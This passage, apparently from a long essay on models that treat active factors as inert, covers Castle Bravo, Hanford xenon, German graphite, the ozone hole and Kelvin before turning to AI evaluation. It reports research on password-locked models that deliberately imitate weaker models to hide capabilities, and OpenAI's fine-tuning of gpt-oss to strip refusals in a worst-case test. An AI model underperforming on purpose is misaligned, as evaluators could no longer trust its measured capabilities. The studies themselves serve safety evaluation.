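| Koon | 7.5% (natural) | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Union | 95% | 3–4 | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 |
| Yankee | 40% | 9.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Nectar | Mainly a fission device | 1.8 | 1.69 | 0.9 |

Romeo fits the usual explanation well. More than 90% of its lithium was lithium-7, and it exceeded its predicted yield by the largest factor of all. Union is hard to explain that way, because only about 5% of its lithium was lithium-7 and it still yielded about twice what its designers expected. Something other than lithium-7 must have made that prediction too low, and the same flaw could have affected Bravo. Because the devices differed in other ways, we can't tell from this comparison how much each cause contributed,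 and lithium-7 may have mattered more in Romeo than in Bravo.

After Bravo, planners raised their prediction for Romeo to 8 megatons, which was still too low. They also raised their prediction for Koon, a Livermore design, from 1 megaton to 1.5, but it produced only 0.11. Later analysis found that neutrons from Koon's first stage had heated its fusion fuel too early. The designers had again missed an effect of one part of the bomb on another, but this one reduced the yield. An evaluator who learned from Bravo only that predictions run low would have greatly overestimated Koon's yield.

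### Why the fallout reached the islands

According to Kunkle and Ristvet, about 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses. The fallout also reached 28 American servicemen on Rongerik Atoll and the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was about 80 miles east of the test. One of the fishermen died that September. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) attributes his death to acute radiation poisoning, though Wellerstein notes a suggestion that his medical treatment was partly to blame. Islanders had health problems for years afterwards.

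Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the main mistake in the Castle Bravo fallout forecast was leaving out the top of the mushroom cloud, and that the unexpectedly high yield only made the fallout worse. Forecasters treated this part of the cloud as inert because they expected debris that rose into the stratosphere, above about 60,000 feet, to stay there until it had dispersed and lost most of its radioactivity. They therefore calculated the fallout from a column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. The actual cloud spread out above that level until it was about 100 miles across, and pulverised coral began falling from it within hours. In the reconstruction that Kunkle and Ristvet consider the most accurate, about 90% of the fallout came from this upper part of the cloud.

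The forecasters had some evidence for their assumption. After Ivy Mike, monitors could account for only about 5% of the debris, which suggested that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Wellerstein's simpler explanation is that the wind carried most of Mike's fallout north over open sea, while the monitors mapped only what went south. A bomb much like Bravo had already produced heavy fallout, but the planners missed it and concluded that there was little. At least one scientist, Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling Mike's cloud, had doubts and in July 1953 reported possible fallout from its upper part. The planners calculated that such particles would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground, and did not consider them dangerous after that long.

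They had also added safety margins by counting fallout for 12 hours instead of the usual 6, including particles down to 70 micrometres across instead of 100, and widening the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These changes enlarged the area that debris from a 15-mile-wide column could reach, but none allowed for a wider column. The task force searched for ships in a wedge of sea that also began only 15 miles wide, so the safety of passing crews depended on the same assumption about the cloud's width.

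Kunkle and Ristvet cite the Union test to support their claim that a smaller explosion would still have contaminated the islands. Union's yield of 6.9 megatons was close to Bravo's predicted yield, and within ten minutes its cloud was 45 miles across and still growing. This shows that a 6-megaton Bravo would also have had a wide cloud, but not how large the doses would have been. Someone who stayed on Rongelap Atoll throughout the tests would have received about 180 roentgens (a measure of radiation exposure) from Bravo and only 3.4 from Union. But Union isn't a fair stand-in for a smaller Bravo, because it exploded on a barge over deep water and so threw up less coral, and because the winds on the day also affect the doses.

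A rough calculation supports them better. If the dose had fallen in proportion to the yield, a 6-megaton Bravo would still have given Rongelap 72 roentgens, while task force personnel averaged about 1.7 roentgens over the entire series. The extra yield probably more than doubled the islanders' exposure, but a correct yield prediction would not have made them safe. The forecast was a false negative because it left out part of the cloud.

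The wind probably mattered less than the public was told. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted south of its predicted line, and Wellerstein lists a change of wind among the things that went wrong. Kunkle and Ristvet compared the forecast with the measured winds and found an error of about 10 degrees at the relevant heights, well within the normal range. Low-level winds blew towards Rongelap, but the debris they carried soon dropped into the trade winds, which took it back to Bikini.

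The planners had allowed for a much larger explosion than they expected. Histories often give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, but eleven days before the test the designers also sent the task force an upper limit, and Kunkle and Ristvet report that 15 megatons fell within it. The task force's policy was to protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, went further and set aircraft distances by his own estimate of the maximum, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

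## Four other physical models that left out something active

We can't tell from Castle Bravo alone which features of the failure were typical. In four other well-known cases, scientists also treated something active as irrelevant: a gas in a nuclear reactor, an impurity in graphite, the surfaces of cloud particles, and the slow flow of solid rock. We remember these cases because the models went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such omissions do harm. But they can help us see how the error arises and why some people caught it much sooner than others.

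### Xenon in the Hanford B Reactor, 1944

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons, and the reaction continues only if, on average, at least one of them splits another nucleus. The designers therefore needed a neutron budget, which compared the neutrons produced by fission with those that escaped or were absorbed by the uranium, graphite, cooling water and aluminium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (2020), the chemical company DuPont based the reactor on designs that the physicist Enrico Fermi had tested in Chicago and on tests at a smaller reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

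The budget left out xenon-135. About 6% of fissions produce this gas, mostly through the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Xenon is one of the least chemically reactive elements, but the xenon-135 nucleus captures neutrons very readily. Its cross section for slow neutrons is about 2.6 million barns (a barn is 10^−24 square centimetres), compared with 767 barns for boron, itself a strong absorber.

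The earlier reactors gave little sign of the problem because they ran at much lower power. A xenon-135 nucleus may capture a neutron, or it may decay first, with a half-life of about nine hours. Let *φ* be the neutron flux (the number of neutrons crossing a square centimetre each second), *σ* the cross section of xenon-135, *λ* its decay rate and *γ* the number of xenon nuclei per fission, about 0.06. Once the amount of xenon is steady, the number of neutrons lost to it per fission is

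*γσφ* / (*λ* + *σφ*).

When the flux is weak, almost all the xenon decays before it can absorb a neutron, so the reactor loses almost no neutrons to it. As the flux rises, the loss approaches six neutrons for every hundred fissions, which is a lot for a reactor with few to spare. DuPont designed the B Reactor to run at 250 megawatts, while the Oak Ridge reactor ran at only a few. An experimenter at Oak Ridge could have measured the neutron balance carefully and still missed the xenon, much as an experimenter using slow neutrons would have missed the tritium from lithium-7.

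The B Reactor started up on September 26, 1944, and shut down on its own the next day. The physicist Leona Woods Marshall remembered it as "just plain dead", according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. The reactor later came back to life without any repairs. Fermi's group worked through the night and identified xenon as the cause of the shutdown. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the xenon decayed while the reactor was off, which allowed the reaction to begin again.

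The remedy was to load more uranium. An earlier design had 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont had built 2,004. *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a letter in the magazine Physics Today, reports that the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 channels in use, 30% more than the earlier design provided. With only 1,500, the reactor could not have run at anything near its intended power.

Accounts differ on why DuPont had built the spare channels. The letter credits an engineer named Worthington, who followed the chemical industry's usual practice of adding a third to the capacity of a plant. A participant whose recollections appear on the Nuclear Museum's website describes joining George Graves, also of DuPont, in warning a senior manager that the reactor would probably fail to reach 250 megawatts. By this account, the two proposed the additional channels just before the shielding blocks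 were due to ship. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* presents Graves as the engineer who demanded "stuff to spare" in case the physicists had missed something. Some of the scientists complained that DuPont was being too cautious.

The physicist John Wheeler had warned that fission products such as xenon might absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. But none of these accounts shows that anyone calculated xenon's effect and chose the number of channels to match. DuPont's caution made it possible to save the reactor, but it was partly luck that 500 channels were enough.

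### Boron in German graphite, 1941

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. German physicists considered heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the project, predicted that carbon would have a capture cross section of 3 millibarns. His colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a chain reaction was possible only if the cross section was at most 7.8 millibarns.

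Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, use wartime reports to reconstruct what happened next. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen sent neutrons through a tightly packed sphere of the purest graphite that the manufacturer Siemens could supply in bulk. They measured the diffusion length *L*, which indicates how far neutrons travel before something captures them, and calculated the capture cross section from

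*σ*_capture = 1 / (3*N*²*σ*_scatter*L*²),

where *N* is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and *σ*_scatter measures how often carbon deflects neutrons. A diffusion length of 36 centimetres gave 9.2 millibarns. Some of that belonged to impurities, so Bothe burned a sample and measured how much the ash absorbed, which was 1.7 millibarns. Subtracting left 7.5 millibarns for carbon, with an uncertainty of 1. Höcker's limit fell inside that range, but Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly worth considering.

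His subtraction assumed that the absorbing impurities stay behind in the ash. Boron doesn't, because some of its atoms lodge inside the graphite crystals and escape as gaseous oxides when the graphite burns. About seven in every million atoms in the Siemens graphite were boron. Park and his co-authors use an effective cross section of 619 barns for boron, so this trace accounts for about

7 × 10^−6 × 619 barns = 4.3 millibarns,

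more than the 3.15 millibarns that carbon itself contributes. Bothe had attributed most of the boron's absorption to the carbon. He had also used too low a value for scattering, as the Americans did. His estimate for pure carbon came out about 2.4 times too high.

Bothe knew that graphite could contain boron, but he had good reasons to rule it out in his own samples. In March 1940, Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle of the University of Göttingen had analysed boron in commercial graphites and found that heating didn't remove it. Bothe had read their report, but it didn't cover the high-purity type he used. Another physicist had examined a sample of that type by spectroscopy, which identifies elements by the light they emit, and found no boron. It also seemed unlikely that an impurity could survive a furnace at 2,400°C and then boil away in a fire at 700°C, and scientists worked out the full explanation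 only in the 1950s. Fermi's group ran into the same puzzle that January, when the ash of an American graphite absorbed less than half of what its measured boron content implied. Leo Szilard, a physicist in the group, suspected that boron was escaping with the smoke. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at the graphite manufacturer National Carbon, thought any such loss would be small and declined to investigate, but Szilard kept pressing.

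In April 1941, Hanle found the boron in the Siemens graphite, in an amount close to his equipment's detection limit. Bothe apparently never heard of the result directly, because the German army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them. An army review in February 1942 mentioned boron but still rejected carbon, on the grounds that purifying it further was impractical, and the physicists concentrated on heavy water.

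Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Heisenberg blamed Bothe after the war, and many popular histories treat the measurement as the mistake that kept Germany from building a reactor. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg attributed the error to air between the graphite blocks. Park and colleagues rule this out because even 1% air would have raised the measured absorption to 17.7 millibarns. They also argue that rejecting German graphite was sensible. Its corrected cross section was 7.7 millibarns, barely under Höcker's limit, compared with 4.1 for the graphite that completed Fermi's first reactor in December 1942. The American graphite was purer mainly because it was made from an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and the steel industry needed what coke was available.

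According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, the historian Mark Walker believes Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project mainly because officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for the war. If he is right, a correct measurement might have changed little.

The evidence about materials is persuasive for 1942, but it doesn't settle what would have happened if Bothe had suspected boron in January 1941. The Americans looked hard for purer coke because they thought impurities might be the problem, and German physicists had less reason to look once carbon itself seemed to be at fault. The most defensible reading is that Bothe was wrong about carbon, but the army may have been right about the graphite it could get. The popular account of this case, like that of lithium-7, describes a real physical error but probably exaggerates its consequences.

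### Polar clouds and the ozone hole, 1985

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial gases that hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, but ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks them up and frees their chlorine. A review by the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, gives the basic cycle by which chlorine then destroys ozone:

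Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can react again. Most of the chlorine soon ends up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which limits the damage because neither destroys ozone. Solomon calls them "inert reservoirs".

The models of the early 1980s included these reactions between gases. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, 1986), presented at a NASA workshop, reports that the models put each reservoir at about 100 times the abundance of ClO at an altitude of about 20 kilometres. With so little chlorine in an active form, ozone at that height seemed safe. Scientists expected the first losses near 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the expected fall in total ozone as about 1% per decade, averaged over the globe.

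The models left out reactions on the surfaces of solid particles. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for clouds to form, and on the cloud particles the two reservoirs react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. At this altitude, most of the ozone loss comes from a variant of the cycle in which two ClO molecules combine, so doubling the ClO roughly quadruples the rate of loss. Neither reservoir does much harm as a gas, and the clouds contain no chlorine. The danger comes from combining them, as with the debugger and the longer token budget in the earlier example.

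This omission was easy to make because such clouds are rare outside the polar regions. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) noted in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that modellers had calculated ozone loss for a single latitude, 30° north, and that others often accepted the results by default as global estimates. The models may have been adequate there, but nobody had shown that they were adequate at the South Pole.

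*On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, reports that spring ozone over Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica, had dropped by about 30%. *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, by Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, reports larger losses by 1987, of more than 50% in total ozone and 95% in places between 15 and 20 kilometres up. Around 80° south, the October average fell from 319 Dobson units (the usual measure of total ozone) in 1979 to 157 in 1987. These losses are not directly comparable with the forecast of 1% per decade, which was a global average for the whole year, but Hartmann and colleagues state that none of the photochemical models had predicted a change of this size.

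Farman and his co-authors found the loss with an instrument on the ground. NASA's satellite software flagged ozone values far outside a range of 200 to 650 Dobson units because it could not process them reliably. Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, both of NASA, deny the popular story that the software threw away years of data showing the hole. When the NASA team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, it noticed the flags within hours. It then compared the satellite values with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high.

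The ground station was wrong. Its staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument, according to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists. The satellite team received correct readings in October 1984 and submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own institution, but the South Pole group's published retraction supports their account. The British and NASA teams had also missed an earlier chance to compare readings. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, a co-author of the British paper, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but his letter reached a different NASA centre from the one that handled the satellite data. The centre with the data was in any case months behind with its processing.

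Farman and his co-authors suspected chlorine but did not suspect the clouds. They proposed that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to rising chlorine, mainly because the added chlorine altered the balance of nitrogen oxides. Solomon and colleagues proposed the surface reaction the following year. Solomon's workshop paper credits the idea to a talk that the chemist Sherwood Rowland gave in 1984, before anyone had published the British data. Later in 1986, Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that found about 100 times as much active chlorine as reactions between gases could explain, according to the Asahi Glass Foundation (2004), which gave Solomon a prize for the work. Tolbert, Rossi and colleagues then studied the reaction in a laboratory, on icy surfaces that imitated the clouds, in *Reaction of Chlorine Nitrate with Hydrogen Chloride and Water* (1987).

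### Kelvin's age of the Earth, 1862

Miners had long known that the ground gets hotter with depth, which means that the Earth is losing heat. In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used this fact in *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* to estimate how long ago the planet had solidified.

Kelvin's model was a solid Earth that began at 7,000°F throughout, with a surface that cooled almost at once and stayed cool. Heat could reach the surface only by conduction, passing from hotter rock to cooler rock without any movement of the rock itself. The cooled outer layer therefore thickens with time, and the rise in temperature with depth becomes gentler. If *V* is the initial difference in temperature, *κ* the rate at which heat spreads through rock, *g* the rise in temperature per foot of depth near the surface and *t* the age, then

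*g* = *V* / √(*πκt*), so *t* = *V*² / (*πκg*²).

With *V* = 7,000°F, *κ* = 400 square feet per year and *g* = 1°F per 50 feet, the age is about 98 million years. Kelvin knew his figures for rock were rough, so he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years. He also considered and rejected a hidden source of chemical heat, preferring to treat the Earth as "merely a warm chemically inert body cooling".

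The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, some 46 times Kelvin's central estimate. He had left out convection, in which hot material rises, cools and sinks, moving heat much faster than conduction does. He did apply convection to the early, molten Earth. But experiments suggested that rock shrinks by about 20% when it freezes, so he reasoned that any crust would sink until the whole globe was nearly solid. Separate calculations had convinced him that the Earth today is stiffer than glass and probably stiffer than steel. The rock is that stiff over the hours of a tide, but it flows over millions of years.

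In 1895, Kelvin's former assistant John Perry challenged the assumption of a rigid interior in the journal *Nature*. An interior that churns beneath a thin solid lid keeps carrying heat to the bottom of the lid, so the temperature gradient near the surface can stay steep for far longer. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter report in *American Scientist* (2007) that a lid 50 kilometres thick makes the measured gradients compatible with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

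Perry also argued that deep rock conducts heat better because it is hotter, and Kelvin attacked that version of the argument. His reply, reprinted as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, cites tests in which heating made no practical difference to the conductivity of basalt and marble and lowered that of three other materials. This was a fair answer to the claim about conductivity, but Kelvin didn't mention convection. He moved towards an even lower age of about 24 million years, which the geologist Clarence King had calculated.

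Kelvin also drew confidence from an estimate of the Sun's age that left out nuclear fusion. Physicists knew of no source for the Sun's energy other than gravity, which could have kept it shining for tens of millions of years. This matched his age for the Earth and looked like independent confirmation, but the two estimates were wrong for different reasons.

England, Molnar and Richter show that including radioactive heat inside the Earth would have left Kelvin's answer almost unchanged. Omitting it was therefore not his main mistake, though most people who know the story think it was, and nobody had discovered radioactivity in 1862. Radioactive decay produces about half as much heat as the Earth now loses, but it does so throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres deep. In Kelvin's model, conduction could draw heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, and that layer holds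 about 5% of the mantle's volume. The planetary scientist David Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, agrees and adds that the Earth would very likely convect even without radioactive heat.

Radioactivity did supply the correct age, because geologists could date rocks by how far the radioactive elements in them had decayed. That may be partly why it also got the credit for explaining the error. Most geologists did not accept that the mantle flows until the 1960s, when they also accepted that continents move. The American Scientist article suggests that this might have happened decades earlier if they had understood Perry.

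### How the four cases differ

| | Direction of the error | Who had warned | Margin | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Reactor looked more powerful than it was | Wheeler, about fission products | About 500 spare channels, which sufficed | None obvious at low power |
| Graphite | Carbon looked worse than it was | Joos and Hanle, about boron in other graphites, ten months before Bothe's test | None | Spectroscopy, at its limit of detection |
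| Ozone | Loss looked smaller than it was | Rowland, about the surface reaction | None for surface reactions | A laboratory test on ice |
| Age of the Earth | Earth looked younger than it was | Perry, 33 years after the estimate | A range of 20 to 400 million years, which was too narrow | Dividing the Earth's heat by its rate of loss |

Xenon and boron both absorb neutrons, but overlooking them led to opposite errors. The Hanford designers predicted a result by adding up known parts, so leaving out xenon made their reactor look better than it was. Bothe started from a measured total and worked back to carbon's share, so he attributed the boron's absorption to carbon, which made carbon look worse than it was. Of the four results, his is closest to a false negative about a capability, and the ozone forecast is closest to a false negative about a hazard.

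This difference also affected how long the errors lasted. At Hanford, the reactor stopped within about a day, and nobody could ignore it. The ozone forecast concerned something that stations were already measuring, and it failed within about a decade. No ordinary event would contradict Kelvin's estimate, and it kept its authority for more than forty years. The German rejection of graphite was even harder to correct by experience, because a team that has rejected a material doesn't build the reactor that would reveal the mistake.

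Someone had raised the right possibility in every case, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because historians look for the people who turned out to be right and seldom record the warnings that turned out to be wrong. Some of the warnings were also more useful than others. Rowland had named the specific reaction, while Wheeler had pointed to a class of substances without saying how large the effect would be. Perry's argument was sound and appeared in a leading journal, but the biologists who welcomed his conclusion admitted that they couldn't follow his reasoning.

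Only DuPont's margin worked. Extra uranium compensates for lost neutrons whatever absorbs them, so the engineers didn't need to know about xenon in advance. Kelvin's range was also wide, with its upper end 20 times its lower end, but it covered only uncertainty about the quantities already in his model, such as the conductivity of rock. The planners of Castle Bravo made the same mistake when they widened the danger zone for fallout without considering a wider cloud.

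Simple checks were available in three of the cases. Stevenson observes that Kelvin could have divided the Earth's total heat by the rate at which it was losing heat. With modern figures, this gives about 10 billion years, roughly twice the true age but much closer than Kelvin's estimate. The calculation doesn't depend on how heat travels through the interior, so it would have exposed the problem without anyone thinking of convection. But a simple check can also mislead. Bothe trusted a spectroscopic test that had found no boron, and NASA's scientists held back a correct satellite measurement because it conflicted with readings from a trusted ground station. At Hanford, a low-power test would have been falsely reassuring, because the xenon began to matter only when the reactor ran at higher power.

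## Fine-tuning access

Testing only the released version of an AI model may be as falsely reassuring as a low-power test at Hanford, because some people will be able to train the model further. Researchers have tried to find out how much this training adds to a model's capabilities by doing it themselves.

### What fine-tuning changes and who can do it

Developers alter a model's weights in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of good answers, and each training step makes the model slightly more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the trainer scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to recognise success, not examples of good answers, but it doesn't work if the model never succeeds, because there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

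With either method, a model may stop refusing, start using a skill that ordinary prompts rarely bring out, or learn something new. Evaluators can't easily tell which of these happened from a score alone, but the difference matters for safety. If the model has only stopped refusing, someone who can't fine-tune it might get the same result with a clever prompt. A newly learned skill is available only to people who can repeat the training or obtain the trained model.

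A developer can fine-tune its own model however it likes. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy and runs it for them. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, warns in a policy brief that this access can weaken safety training even when the customer's examples are harmless. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can fine-tune them without the developer's help. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), the risk of theft is one reason Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests versions without safety training.

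Outside evaluators may have less access than a customer. Those who tested GPT-4 could not fine-tune it. One of them explains in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* that they looked for mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, corrected them by hand, and checked whether the model could then finish the task. This was a sensible way to allow for a component they couldn't test, but it relied on their judgment of what fine-tuning could fix, so they could overestimate the model by correcting too much or underestimate it by correcting too little.

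### METR's estimate from 2024

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much a model improves through work done after its initial training. METR wanted to estimate how large a safety margin evaluators should leave for later improvements by the developer or by someone who had stolen the weights. It ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including repairing servers, building simple web services, answering hard science questions and making rough numerical estimates. Few of the tasks were related to dangerous capabilities, but METR hoped that those capabilities would follow a similar pattern of improvement.

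| Configuration | Success rate (with 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The June 2023 version with METR's tools, prompting and answer selection | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model's weights after the initial training on text. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's improvements included tools for browsing and editing files, and a separate model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together they added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to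 act as an agent, but still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real and large enough to matter. The interval for METR's best configuration runs from 32% to 44%, so an evaluator with a threshold of 40% could not have treated the improvements as inert on this evidence.

METR gave reasons why the gains might be too high. It chose tasks that it expected to suit these agents, and kept some groups of tasks only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had succeeded on at least one. This selection tends to exaggerate the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training, which could probably have scored above 5% with better prompts.

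The measured gains may also be too low for other reasons. OpenAI may already have optimised GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, which would leave more room for improvement on dangerous ones. METR had to fine-tune through OpenAI's customer interface, which allowed only supervised fine-tuning and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. The last 8 points therefore came mainly from changes around the model. The experiment measured what OpenAI's general post-training had added, but not what an attacker could add by training the finished model for one dangerous task.

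### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

METR could not know how high GPT-4 would have scored with perfect elicitation, so it couldn't tell how much its own elicitation had missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding a capability in a model and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and compared their performance with what the password unlocked.

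Fine-tuning on a few good examples was usually enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject in which the model had hidden nothing did little to recover performance on the rest. Evaluators who train a model on harmless stand-in tasks could therefore miss hidden capabilities if the model underperforms only on the dangerous tasks.

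Poor examples worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on a weaker model's answers, the locked models surpassed the weaker model but often remained far below their performance with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like those of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The problem grows as models improve, because a model that is better than every available teacher can't get good enough examples from any of them.

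Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of good examples, and it recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining the faults in code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. An evaluator who didn't know about the password would have seen a model that started badly and improved little over a long training run, and would naturally but wrongly have concluded that it couldn't do mathematics.

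Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to recover the capabilities by prompting, because they had made no special effort to make their models resist it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes an experiment that tried prompting on password-locked models and on a new kind designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden capability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered it from the new kind. So an evaluator who relied on the multiple-choice results would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning was unnecessary. *The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, and its results suggest that combining several techniques works better still.

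A lock that researchers install may be easier to open than whatever hides a skill in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models on a toy task. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, but fine-tuning eventually unlocked them all. More fundamentally, these experiments concern only skills the model already has, so they can show that an elicitation method fails to find a known skill but not how much a determined attacker could teach a model that lacks it.

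### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to consider both possibilities in 2025, when it was preparing to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before release. OpenAI produced one version that no longer refused harmful requests. It then used reinforcement learning to train one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for cybersecurity, on 264 hacking challenges.

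They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could do substantial further training but not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Few attackers would have had such resources in 2025, so the assumption was cautious. But the expertise may not stay scarce. In one test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a small open-weight model, a single processor and five hours, and asked it to plan and carry out the further training itself.

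OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed-weight model it had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill. In cybersecurity, the training slightly raised the score on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the score was still below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

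The comparison with o3 is good evidence because OpenAI gave the extra training to gpt-oss and not to o3. If a model is still no better than o3 after experts have tried to make it dangerous, and o3 is below High, then the decision to release it doesn't depend on assuming that this kind of fine-tuning is inert, though it still assumes that the tests measure danger fairly and that o3 was classified correctly. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models and found that it was generally the most capable in biology, though often only slightly. Its real advantage may have been smaller, since OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the other models.

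Wallace and colleagues conclude that most of the biology model's improvement came from removing its refusals and from the browsing tool, though the model had also become more skilled. On a test that asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. These two scores don't measure how capable the model already was, but OpenAI also tested a version with only the refusals removed, so it could estimate the effect of the rest of the training.

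Cybersecurity training achieved little, partly because the released gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these general skills, and practice on hacking challenges didn't improve them much. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions brought no improvement either. These results agree with METR's tentative conclusion that GPT-4's developer had already achieved most of the easy gains through its own post-training.

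Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real adversary might do better, because their own training sets were small and included no real unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were simple. An adversary could also restore the knowledge that OpenAI had tried to limit by filtering hazardous biology out of the original training text and roughly halving several biology datasets. They think restoring it might not bring quick gains, because o4-mini, a similar model trained without the halving, did no better on biology than the model they tested once neither refused.

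OpenAI did not test whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss more capable at AI self-improvement, as it had for the other two kinds of risk it tracks. It considered the model far from High in that area and thought further fine-tuning was unlikely to help much. The poor results in cybersecurity make this plausible, since both fields require the same general skills, but it is still an assumption of inertness.

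### METR's review of the study

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise its method while there was still time to change it. METR read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on o4-mini. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented.

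The most useful recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in published laboratory procedures. METR noticed that o3 had beaten the experts on OpenAI's three other biology tests and fallen short only on this one, so whether a model counted as High might depend on its ProtocolQA score. OpenAI corrected faults in the test that had inflated scores, and added training data that resembled the test more closely. Without that data, a model might have scored low only because it had not been trained on the task.

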